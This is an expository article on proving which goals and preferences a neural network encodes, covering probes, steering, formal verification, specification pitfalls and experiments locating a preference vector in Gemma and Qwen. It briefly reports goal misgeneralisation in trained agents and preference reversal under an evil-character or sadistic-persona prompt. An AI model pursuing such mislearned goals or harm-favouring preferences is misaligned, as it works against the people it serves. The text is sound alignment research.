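# Proving what goals and preferences a learned model encodes

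## What it means to prove something about a model's goals

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network does well on examples or in a simulated task, and nobody writes down a list of goals for it. If the trained network ranks some outcomes above others, that ranking is in the weights and in the numbers the network computes as it runs, so finding out what it is requires examining them. Proving what goals a model encodes requires both interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal numbers represent, and formal verification, which tries to prove that a network has a given property on every input in a stated range. Nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) write in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*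 that present networks are effectively black boxes, so nobody can formally verify that they will reliably behave as intended.

### Activations, probes and steering

A network computes in layers. In the simplest networks, a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a fixed function, often max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. A layer's output for a given input is called its activation. An activation with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space, and the space of all activations at that layer is the representation space. The space is semantic when its directions or regions correspond to meanings.

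*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains the two basic experiments, probing and steering, with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". Both use a language model's activation h at the last word. A probe is a simple function of h, usually a linear one that multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds up the results. If the sum passes some threshold when the subject is plural and stays below it otherwise, the probe reads off grammatical number. Steering replaces h with h + v, for some fixed vector v, and lets the model continue. If "are" becomes more likely relative to "is", then v steers towards the plural.

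A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. As Levine warns, the probe may track something merely correlated with the quantity that matters, and only an intervention can distinguish the two. One intervention is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces part of an activation with its value from a different input and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

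The same caution applies to preferences. A network may represent an ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and identifies a preference vector in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The vector is the weight vector of a probe that predicts the model's utilities. From here on, an "encoded preference" means a quantity computable from activations that predicts which options the model favours, changes when its preferences change, and influences its choices.

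### Reward, utility, preference and goal

The terms "reward", "preference", "utility" and "goal" overlap in ordinary speech but have distinct meanings here. A reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to what the system did and uses to adjust the weights. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options score higher. A goal is an outcome, or a set of outcomes, that the system selects its actions to bring about.

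A trained model can pursue a goal that differs from the one it was rewarded for. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required one key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the agents were tested with more keys than boxes, they kept competently collecting keys, even though most of the keys had no box left to open. So we can't determine what a trained system pursues by reading the reward function in its training code.

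Utility has a precise theory behind it, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Start with a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over them, such as a coin flip between a holiday and nothing. Suppose an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, which Levine puts in plain words:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a cycle.
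- Continuity: small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

Then there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. This u is unique up to replacing it with au + b, where a > 0.

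Suppose an agent assigns three outcomes utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. It prefers the middle outcome for certain to a coin flip between the worst and the best, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Multiplying every utility by 10 and subtracting 3 gives −3, 3 and 7, and the agent still prefers the middle outcome, because the coin flip is now worth 2. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the order of the outcomes, but the agent now prefers the coin flip, because 0.5 is more than 0.36. Hence "the model assigns this outcome a utility of 0.7" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero and a unit, and a negative utility doesn't mean that the model treats the outcome as bad. Claims about which of two outcomes has the higher utility are meaningful without that choice, as are claims about whether one difference in utility is twice another.

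Also, the theorem shows only that an agent satisfying the four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The agent could do this with a lookup table and no internal representation of u. Real systems may not satisfy the conditions. The usual argument that they should is that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade around the cycle and end up poorer, but Levine objects that exact expected-utility maximisation assumes unlimited computing power. Whether or not a network satisfies the conditions, the claim that it encodes a utility function is about its internals and needs separate evidence.

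### Where a goal might sit in a network

Ngo and colleagues say that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They decided against a stricter definition, which would require an internal value, reward or utility function over high-level outcomes, because it is hard to specify what would qualify. Their definition doesn't explicitly separate terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental ones, though they note that a strict reading of "consistently" would include only terminal goals.

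A clear example is PlaNet, an agent that *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced to control simulated bodies from camera images. PlaNet uses three of its learned parts when it acts. An encoder estimates the current state from the images so far, as a vector in a compact internal space. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A reward model predicts the reward associated with a state. To choose an action, PlaNet samples many candidate action sequences, uses the transition model to predict the states each would lead to, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples new sequences around the best ones and repeats the process. Finally, it takes the first action of the result and plans again at the next step. It has no separate policy or value network.

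So a claim about what PlaNet aims at is a claim about a specific component, the reward model, but two gaps remain. First, the reward model scores internal vectors, and Ngo and colleagues concede that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned, so somebody still has to establish what a highly scored vector corresponds to in the world. Second, the action taken depends on the transition model and on a search over a limited sample of action sequences, as well as on the scores.

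The hard case is a single network with no separate reward module. Ngo and colleagues thought that such a network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, but said it was an open question how much existing networks do so. Researchers have since found representations of plans in small networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no explicit model of its environment that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes on the agent's internal state to predict, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the raw board, and by altering the representations the researchers could make the agent form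 and carry out different plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered another Sokoban network. They found that particular channels store future moves and that weights between the channels encode how each move changes position.

Both groups found plans, but a goal is whatever makes one plan better than another. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) came closer to finding a goal, and also showed how easily a search can miss part of the mechanism behind it. The study identified 11 channels that tracked the location of cheese in a maze and edited them to send the network to other squares. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing a single channel gave an average of 0.647 on the study's measure of how strongly the network headed for the chosen square, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself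 worked better still, and the paper concludes that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside those channels.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence for language models. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with several steps and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output encodes the next step. Descriptions generated from those outputs three tokens before the code for a step began matched that step more than 90% of the time, as judged by another language model. When the researchers transplanted the encoding from that position into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in about 87% of cases. However, blocking the 122 heads' access to the task left performance largely intact, and performance fell sharply only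 when the researchers did the same to a broader set of 250. A true statement about the 122 heads is therefore not enough to establish how the model will behave.

Sen Sharma and colleagues use the word "goal" carefully because their evidence suggests that the model keeps recomputing the encoding from the prompt instead of maintaining it. This counts as a goal on philosophical accounts that require only an explicit representation whenever the content causes behaviour, but not on those that require one sustained state. The encoded content, "Check whether the word is a palindrome", is also an instruction from the prompt, and encoding it doesn't give the model a ranking of outcomes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established methodology for reliably attributing goals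 to such systems.

### Proof and test

All of the findings above come from running the network on a sample of inputs. A proof covers every input in a stated region, and the claim typically has the form "for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0", where D is the region and f is computed by the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a minimal example. Let f(x) = x, let x range over all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and claim that f(x) ≥ 1. Tests at 1, 1.03 and 1.1 all pass, but the claim is false because 0.99 lies in the region and f(0.99) is 0.99. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about a region, but passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove it without some argument about the points in between.

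A verifier is a program that looks for such an argument and answers true, false or unknown. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity give the standard definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). A verifier is sound if the claim holds whenever it answers true, and complete if it answers true whenever the claim holds. (The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also requires that a complete method never answer unknown and that any violation it reports be real.) A program that always answers unknown is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers true when it finds none is complete but unsound, since it may have missed one. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds that enclose all the network's possible outputs, and *FAME* (2026) explains that when these bounds are too loose, the verifier answers "don't know"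 about a true property.

A soundness proof applies only to a particular mathematical object, and Szász and colleagues show that this object usually differs from the deployed network. Verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The researchers built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

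### A toy model and four requirements

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. Each option has two inputs, help a, between 0.5 and 1, and harm b, between 0 and 1. (These letters have nothing to do with the constants in au + b.) The network computes

h1 = max(0, a − b)
h2 = max(0, a + b)
u = h1 − h2

and picks the option with the higher score u. The pair (h1, h2) is the activation, and the representation space is a plane.

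Suppose the first option has help 0.9 and harm 0.2. Then h1 = 0.7, h2 = 1.1 and u = −0.4. The second option has help 0.6 and harm 0.8, so a − b = −0.2, which gives h1 = 0, h2 = 1.4 and u = −1.4. The network picks the first option because its u is higher.

A proof about this network can be correct and still not establish what we wanted to know. Levine illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical tool that gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. A meaningful proof about goals needs four things.

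1. The right quantity was found. Suppose a researcher takes −h2 for the model's utility. On the pair above it gives the right ranking. But an option with help 0.5 and harm 0.3 has h2 = 0.8 and u = −0.6, so −h2 places it above the first option and the network does not. Any theorem about −h2 would concern the wrong number.

2. The quantity means what it is said to mean. "Harm" is only a label on an input. If whatever supplies b really measures how alarming a description sounds, every theorem about u and b stays true, and none of them is about harm. This link between the representation and the world is called grounding.

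3. The claim holds throughout the region. Consider the claim that help makes no difference to the score. For every option with harm up to 0.5 it is correct, since h1 − h2 then works out to −2b, and a tester who drew only such options would see it pass every time. At harm 0.8, raising help from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the score from −1.4 to −1.5.

4. The quantity determines choice. Scores in the toy model always lie between −2 and 0. Add a final stage that gives a bonus of 3 to whichever option comes first in the list, and the first option wins every time. The score is still there, with the same meaning and the same provable properties, and it no longer decides anything.

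## Writing a claim about encoded preferences that can be checked

A specification is the formal statement a proof is meant to establish. "The model dislikes harm" isn't one, because it doesn't specify which number measures the dislike, which options it applies to, or what else the prompt may contain. In the formulas below, x, y and z are options, and u(x) is the score the network gives to x.

### Five kinds of claim

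An ordering claim is that every option in one group outscores every option in another:

for all x in G and all y in B: u(x) > u(y)

For the toy model, let G be the options with harm at most 0.1 and B those with harm at least 0.5. The claim is then true and short enough to prove by hand. It allows any ranking of the options with harm between 0.1 and 0.5. Without this gap, the network would have to separate options whose harm differs only slightly, which a learned network will often fail to do.

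An invariance claim is that some irrelevant feature makes little or no difference to the score:

for all x and y that differ only in that feature: |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ ε

If the feature is help, setting ε = 0 gives the claim that failed in the toy model once harm rose above 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the claim is true, and the worst case is at harm 1, where help of 0.5 gives a score of −1.5 and help of 1 gives −2. A small ε doesn't guarantee that the choice stays the same, because two options' scores may differ by less than ε. For a language model, the order in which the prompt lists the options is one feature that should be irrelevant. Gilg and colleagues randomised that order when they measured utilities. This keeps position from biasing the estimates on average, but it doesn't show that the model would choose the same task in either order.

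A coherence claim rules out cycles:

for all x, y and z: if the network picks x over y and y over z, it picks x over z

The toy model's preferences can't form a cycle, because it compares one number per option. But a network that reads both options at once can have cyclic preferences. Suppose it picks the more helpful option when the harms differ by less than 0.1, and the less harmful option otherwise. Given three options with help 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and harm 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, it picks the second over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third. Language models usually see both options in one prompt, so their preferences may not be coherent.

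One can also claim that a network lacks a given preference, such as a preference for more harm:

for all x and y with equal help: if x has less harm, then u(x) ≥ u(y)

This is true of the toy model, but it concerns only one score, and a large network may hold the same information in several places. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations, Gemma still made the same choice on 98 to 99% of pairs. So a proof that this direction carries no preference for harm would not show that Gemma has no such preference.

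Finally, a claim of agreement compares the network with a reference utility r:

for all x and y: if r(x) > r(y) + m, then u(x) > u(y)

If r is minus the harm, the toy model fails the claim with m = 0, because it gives −1.6 to an option with help 1 and harm 0.8 but −1.4 to a more harmful option with help 0.5 and harm 0.9. The claim holds with m = 0.25. The formula can't establish whether r captures what any person values.

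### What the statement has to fix

For a language model, u is usually the reading of a linear probe, w · h, where h is an activation and w the probe's weight vector. An ordering claim then becomes:

for all p in P, x in G and y in B: w · h(p, x) > w · h(p, y)

Here p is everything in the prompt except the option, including any instruction to play a character. The activation also depends on the model's weights, the layer, and the position in the text where the researcher reads it. Results from Gilg and colleagues show that each of these can change the answer.

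The researchers compared harmful tasks with harmless rewrites on the same topics. In Gemma's default state, the probe scored the harmless versions higher by 4.52 on average. After a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15. So the claim "harmless tasks score higher" is true on average if P contains only ordinary prompts, but false if P contains only that character prompt. The reversal also depended on where the researchers read the activation. It appeared at the end of a reply they had written for the model, but at the end of the user's message the difference only shrank towards zero.

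The layer matters because the best layer for reading a quantity may not be the best one for changing it. In Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, while steering had its largest effect at layer 23. The weights matter because a probe can stop working after further training. When the researchers trained a copy of Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic character, the original model's probe gave predictions that had a correlation of −0.10 with the copy's utilities, while a probe fitted to the copy reached 0.71. A claim checked on one set of weights therefore has to be checked again if the model is trained further.

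The options in these experiments were 6,000 tasks from five public collections, each something a user might ask for. A theorem about these tasks wouldn't cover states of the world, such as the model being switched off next week.

These published results are averages and correlations, but the formula requires the inequality to hold for every pair. The average difference can be 4.52 even if the inequality is reversed for many individual pairs. A specification can require less than every pair, for instance "at least 95% of the pairs in this list", but it has to give the fraction and the list.

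The writer also chooses whether the claim covers inputs or activations. In the toy model, the claim that the score is never positive is true for every option but false for the square of activations with both entries between 0 and 2. That square contains (1, 0.5), which scores 0.5, but no option produces this activation because h1 never exceeds h2. A region of representation space is often easier to describe than the set of activations that prompts can produce, but a claim about the whole region may fail at points the model never reaches.

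### Claims that change with the coordinates

The toy model's preference vector is (1, −1), because u = h1 − h2. If we multiply the weights that feed h1 by 10 and divide the weight that carries h1 to the score by 10, the score stays the same for every input. This is because max(0, 10z) = 10 × max(0, z), so the new h1 is ten times the old one. But the preference vector is now (0.1, −1). The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the old and new preference vectors, it is 0.77. So the specification "the preference vector has cosine at least 0.9 with (1, −1)" is true of the first network and false of the second, even though their scores are always identical.

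Steering has the same problem. In the first network, adding the preference vector to the activation raises the score by 2, half through h1 and half through h2. In the second, adding that network's own preference vector raises the score by 1.01, nearly all through h2. "Steer along the preference vector" therefore describes two different interventions. In general, if a matrix A turns each activation h into Ah, the equivalent of a steering vector v is Av, but the equivalent of a probe's weight vector w is (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. This keeps the probe's reading w · h the same but generally changes the cosines between weight vectors.

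This problem could affect several figures from Gilg and colleagues. They refitted the probe five times, each time leaving out one collection of tasks, and report cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original "in raw activation coordinates". They also compared preference vectors across layers, and found cosines of at least 0.5 among the later layers and near zero between early and late ones. Probes fitted to different characters had an average cosine of only 0.09, though they warn against concluding from this that the characters use different features. Language models contain steps that divide an activation by its overall size, so nobody can rescale a single entry as freely as in the toy model. The original coordinates are therefore not entirely arbitrary, but the problem remains, because an entry that varies a lot across inputs needs only a small weight in a probe to have a large effect on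 the reading.

The paper uses two partial remedies. It measures steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer, so the effect of rescaling cancels out if all entries are rescaled by the same factor, but not if only h1 is rescaled. Before comparing characters, it also standardises each character's utilities to a common mean and spread, because their zeros and units are arbitrary. For the same reason, a specification with the condition "outscores by at least 0.8" must give the range of the scores.

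A more thorough remedy uses the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which records how the entries vary together. It replaces the product w₁ · w₂ in the cosine with w₁ᵀΣw₂ and makes the same replacement in the two lengths. This gives the correlation between the two probes' readings, which stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. For the two toy networks, the correlation is exactly 1. Because Σ depends on the inputs, the specification must also include a distribution of inputs.

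Where possible, it is simpler to state the claim in terms of inputs, scores and choices. The better evidence for sharing between characters in Gilg and colleagues has this form. For all 42 ordered pairs of characters, a probe fitted to the first character predicted the second's utilities better than the first's own utilities did.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Multiplying h1 by 10 doesn't change whether h1 is above zero, so this kind of rescaling doesn't affect a specification that refers only to which neurons are active (have a positive value). Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) proposed such specifications for image classifiers in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, though for a reason other than rescaling.

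Most specifications for classifiers at the time took a known image and required the same label for every image within a small distance of it, where distance is the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Geng and colleagues found a test image of a handwritten 1 whose nearest training image was 0.53 away. But the network misclassified an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8, so no provable region around the training image could include the test image.

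Their alternative is a pair of lists, one of neurons that must be active and one of neurons that must be inactive, with all other neurons free. To build the pattern for the digit 1, they ran the training images of 1s through the network. They put a neuron on the first list if it was active for at least a fraction δ of the images, and on the second if it was active for at most 1 − δ. The specification is:

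for all images x that follow the pattern for 1: the score for 1 exceeds the score for every other digit

With δ = 0.99, a verifier called Marabou proved this for every possible input that follows the pattern. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 1,135 images of 1s in its test set, and 959 of them followed the pattern. The paper's headline figure of 84% is this share, so it applies only to the digit 1. The patterns for the other digits covered between 71% and 82% of their own test images.

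Lowering δ makes the property easier to prove, but fewer inputs are covered. At δ = 1 the lists are shorter and 1,124 of the test images followed the pattern, but some inputs that followed it got another label. At δ = 0.9 only 126 test images followed it. The method was less successful on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. With δ = 0.9 and the largest distance tried, the researchers could prove the property for three of seven images, and they checked each image against only one wrong label. They left transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to future work.

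A pattern can specify where a claim about preferences applies. In the toy model, h1 is active exactly when help exceeds harm. For every option that follows the pattern "h1 active", help makes no difference to the score. If help and harm are spread evenly over their ranges, this exact invariance claim covers 75% of options. But a pattern describes the network's state, and a label such as "the pattern for 1" is only as reliable as the examples used to assign it. Geng and colleagues show one test image labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 1.

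### The utility theorem in Lean

Of the five kinds of claim, coherence has the most developed theory. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) presents Lean 4 proofs of both halves of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes. Lean 4 is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. The first half of the theorem is that a utility function exists. Li proves this by picking a best and a worst outcome, then giving each outcome the utility t at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery with probability t of the best and 1 − t of the worst. The other half is that this function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

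This is the textbook argument, but the continuity condition that Li prints is stronger than the textbook one, and too strong. It applies to any lotteries L, M and N where the agent finds L at least as good as M, M at least as good as N, and L strictly better than N. It then requires some mixture of L and N that the agent strictly prefers to M. But L and M can be the same lottery. Suppose both are a holiday for certain, and N is nothing for certain. The agent must then strictly prefer some gamble between the holiday and nothing to the certain holiday, which the independence condition rules out. So the only agents that meet the printed conditions are indifferent between all lotteries, and a utility of 0 for every outcome represents them. An easy fix is to apply the continuity condition only when the agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N. Lean accepted the proof because the theorem does follow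 from the conditions as written.

Li then turns to reward learning, in which a system fits a utility function to recorded human comparisons. Li claims that the learned preferences will be complete and transitive if the data have enough coverage and are consistent, and the model fits them. The main text describes this result as proved, but the code declares it as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and the appendix says so too. The conditions are also much weaker than their names suggest. Data have "coverage" if they contain at least one comparison. They are "consistent" if no comparison appears both ways round, so data that rank A over B, B over C and C over A still count as consistent.

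The axiom is redundant for models that use the default preference relation and false for some that don't. In the code, a learned model consists of a utility function and a preference relation, which by default is "has at least as much expected utility". Preferences defined this way are complete and transitive whatever the data, because the ordering of the real numbers is. But Lean lets a user replace the default. Suppose someone supplies a relation that ranks lottery A over lottery B and relates no other lotteries, together with a dataset containing only that comparison. All three conditions hold, but the relation isn't complete, which contradicts the axiom. Lean will accept a proof of any statement from that contradiction.

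Even if all of this were fixed, a proof of coherence would not show what the agent wants. Li also proves that preferences based on expected utility satisfy independence, and the proof works for any utility function. If we replace u with −u in the toy model, the network's preferences remain exactly as coherent, but it picks the more harmful of any two options with equal help.

### Claims that cannot fail

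A claim is vacuous if it is true only because nothing could have made it false. For example, "every toy option with help below 0.4 scores above 100" is true only because no toy option has help below 0.4. A claim about a pattern that requires h2 to be inactive is vacuous for the same reason, since h2 is at least 0.5 for every option. A pattern with two empty lists has the opposite problem, because it matches every input and so distinguishes none. Geng and colleagues found a milder form of this problem at δ = 1, where they could construct inputs that matched the patterns of any two digits at once. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input matches the patterns of two digits at once.

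A claim can also be true by definition. If "the model's utility" means whatever number its choices maximise, no experiment could show that the model fails to maximise its utility. Gilg and colleagues avoid this by fitting the probe on one set of tasks and testing it on other tasks whose utilities came from a separate round of choices.

The conclusion may also be too weak. Li defines an aligned AI partly by a safety condition that, for any lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery the AI finds at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so an AI that seeks out catastrophes meets this condition. A neighbouring condition is meant to make the AI defer to people. Li explains it correctly in words, but the printed code swaps two lotteries, so it requires the AI to rank what people like less at least as high as what they like more.

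Two quick checks would catch most of these faults before anyone attempts a proof. The first is to give an example that the claim covers. For the toy ordering claim, an option with help 0.9 and harm 0.05 belongs to the low-harm group and scores −0.1, and one with help 0.6 and harm 0.8 belongs to the high-harm group and scores −1.4. Li's continuity condition fails this check if the example must be an agent that prefers a holiday to nothing. The second check is to break the network on purpose and see whether the claim becomes false. Reversing the sign of the toy model's score makes the ordering claim false for that same pair of options, but the coherence claim stays true. Li's safety condition still holds after any change to the AI's preferences that leaves them complete.

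## Finding where a model encodes its preferences

The specifications above take the score u as given. In the toy model we can read u off the formula, but a language model has no such formula, so researchers start from its behaviour. They record the model's choices, assign each option a number that accounts for those choices, and look for a direction in the activations that predicts the numbers. Gilg and colleagues did this for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

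### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the fitting method in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to measure how often a model chose each one.

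The method assumes that an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever option is higher at the time. The probability of picking x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the fraction is 0.71 and the model should pick x 76% of the time. A program searches for the values of μ and σ that make the recorded choices most likely, and each option's μ is its utility.

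In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the spacing between utilities comes from preferences over lotteries. Here it comes from inconsistent choices, so two options end up close together when the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. The toy model always picks the same option from a given pair, so its choices show the order of the options but not the distances between them. For a language model, the size of a fitted difference depends partly on the assumption about bell curves.

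The program returns utilities even when the choices follow no ranking, so the fit needs checking. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, with a minimum of 88.9%. As the title suggests, a ranking that predicts a model's answers may still not work as an incentive elsewhere.

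A good fit on average could also hide several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies treated cycles as a reliability problem to correct, and examines whether one model's repeated choices instead mix several orderings. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Each ranking is coherent, but the majority choices form a cycle. The best single utility function gives all three options the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. If a real model works like this, a specification about "its utility" refers to an average that the model may never compute.

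In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) reported a related failure. They asked models for numbers, such as how much a described person would pay for an item, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The answers are the model's estimates of a person's tastes, so they cast doubt on the method more than on the model's own preferences.

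### From utilities to a direction

Gilg and colleagues instead had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, so their data record choices between things the model could do rather than opinions about states of the world. They used 4,000 of the 6,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it.

For each task, the researchers recorded the activation at the marker that closes the user's turn, before the model had written anything. In Gemma, this activation is a list of 5,376 numbers. A linear fit has one weight for each number, which made more weights than tasks, so an ordinary fit could match the training utilities exactly but predict new ones badly. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to reduce this risk.

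On tasks outside the training set, the probe's readings correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.867 and with Qwen's at 0.943. The squares of these correlations give the share of variation the probe accounts for, about 75% and 89%. When the researchers fitted the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the one left out, the correlations were 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

A probe could reach these correlations without detecting how the model evaluates a task. If a model dislikes harmful requests, a probe that only detects harmful requests will predict the model's utilities well. In Gemma, a probe at layer 2 reached a correlation of about 0.6, even though activations that early in the network probably reflect little more than the words of the task.

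To test how well content alone predicts the utilities, the researchers fitted another probe to them, using vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate network that turns text into vectors. The probes on both language models predicted the utilities better than the encoder's probe did, by a wider margin on unseen topics. But the encoder's probe may have picked up some evaluation as well as content, because it was also fitted to the utilities. It also separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message. A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes how strongly the model prefers it.

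### Same task, different character

The reversal under the evil character is a test of this kind. In Gemma, the gap went from 4.52 in favour of harmless tasks to 1.15 in favour of harmful ones. On the same conversations, the text encoder's gap shrank from 3.23 in the default state to 1.01 under the evil prompt, but it was still in favour of the harmless versions. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the text alone doesn't account for the reversal in Gemma.

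The encoder's reading did move in the same direction, though, by 2.22 compared with Gemma's 5.67, so part of the shift can occur in a network that makes no choices. The full reversal also appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the prewritten reply. In Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero there and at the end of the user's message. The control was Aura, a character who claims to have experiences but has no taste for harm. Aura's prompt narrowed the gap everywhere but never reversed it.

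Smaller changes to the prompt gave clearer results in both models. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's reading had a correlation of about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices on the relevant tasks. The researchers then gave the model conflicting tastes. For instance, they told it that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, and offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. It isn't clear from the prompt how much the model should like this task, but the correlation was still 0.88. They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to describe the character as either fascinated or bored by some subject. Among 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest change in the probe's reading in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

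So the probe's reading changes when the preference does. However, a probe that detected "this text describes someone who would enjoy this task" would also pass all these tests. A model needs that information to write a convincing novel, even if its own choices don't depend on it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene.

### Steering the choice

The researchers took 150 pairs of tasks. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the preference vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it from those over the other's. With the vector scaled to 6% of the average activation length, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and reversing the signs brought this down to about 1%. These figures are one result, because reversing the signs favours the other task, so the percentages have to add up to 100. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers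 chose 6% after seeing the results, and they describe the range as exploratory.

Pushing only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of pushing both. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of the effect came from pushing a task down rather than up. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already assigns a high value to most harmless tasks, which leaves little room to increase it.

The researchers fitted a separate probe at each layer, and the vector that steers differs from the one behind the main prediction results. The reversal under the evil character comes from the probe at layer 32, while steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Steering failed above layer 35, although the preference remained readable there. An activation-patching experiment suggests why. The researchers ran Gemma on the same pair in the opposite order, then copied the activation at the end-of-turn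 marker into the original run. Copying it at a single layer reversed the choice more than half the time between layers 28 and 34, and almost never from layer 35 on. Gemma may therefore evaluate the tasks at the tokens that describe them, then store the choice at the marker for later layers to read, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

This favours layer 23 for a specification. The probe there had a held-out correlation of 0.874, so the same vector both predicts and steers. A theorem about the probe at layer 32 would have less causal evidence behind it.

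Steering failed in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's. In a pilot with ten pairs and six layers, the largest shift in choice was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering didn't help. The pilot was small, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may weaken the effect of steering at one layer. Still, a representation has to influence choices to count as an encoded preference, and nobody has shown that the one the probe found in Qwen does.

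Even Gemma does not rely on the vector alone to choose, since it made almost exactly the same choices after the researchers removed it. Removing a random direction at the same layers had a larger effect, leaving only 75 to 96% of choices unchanged. The researchers also fitted a new probe to what remained after removing the vector. It predicted utilities almost as well as the original probe on familiar topics, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Across a range of characters, it did about as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The researchers claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is unique.

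Steering is also limited in what it can show, because it can create activations that the network never reaches by itself. In the toy model, the option with help 0.9 and harm 0.2 has the activation (0.7, 1.1). Adding the preference vector (1, −1) gives (1.7, 0.1), which scores 1.6. No option produces that activation or scores above 0, so the experiment shows only how the last step treats an artificial activation.

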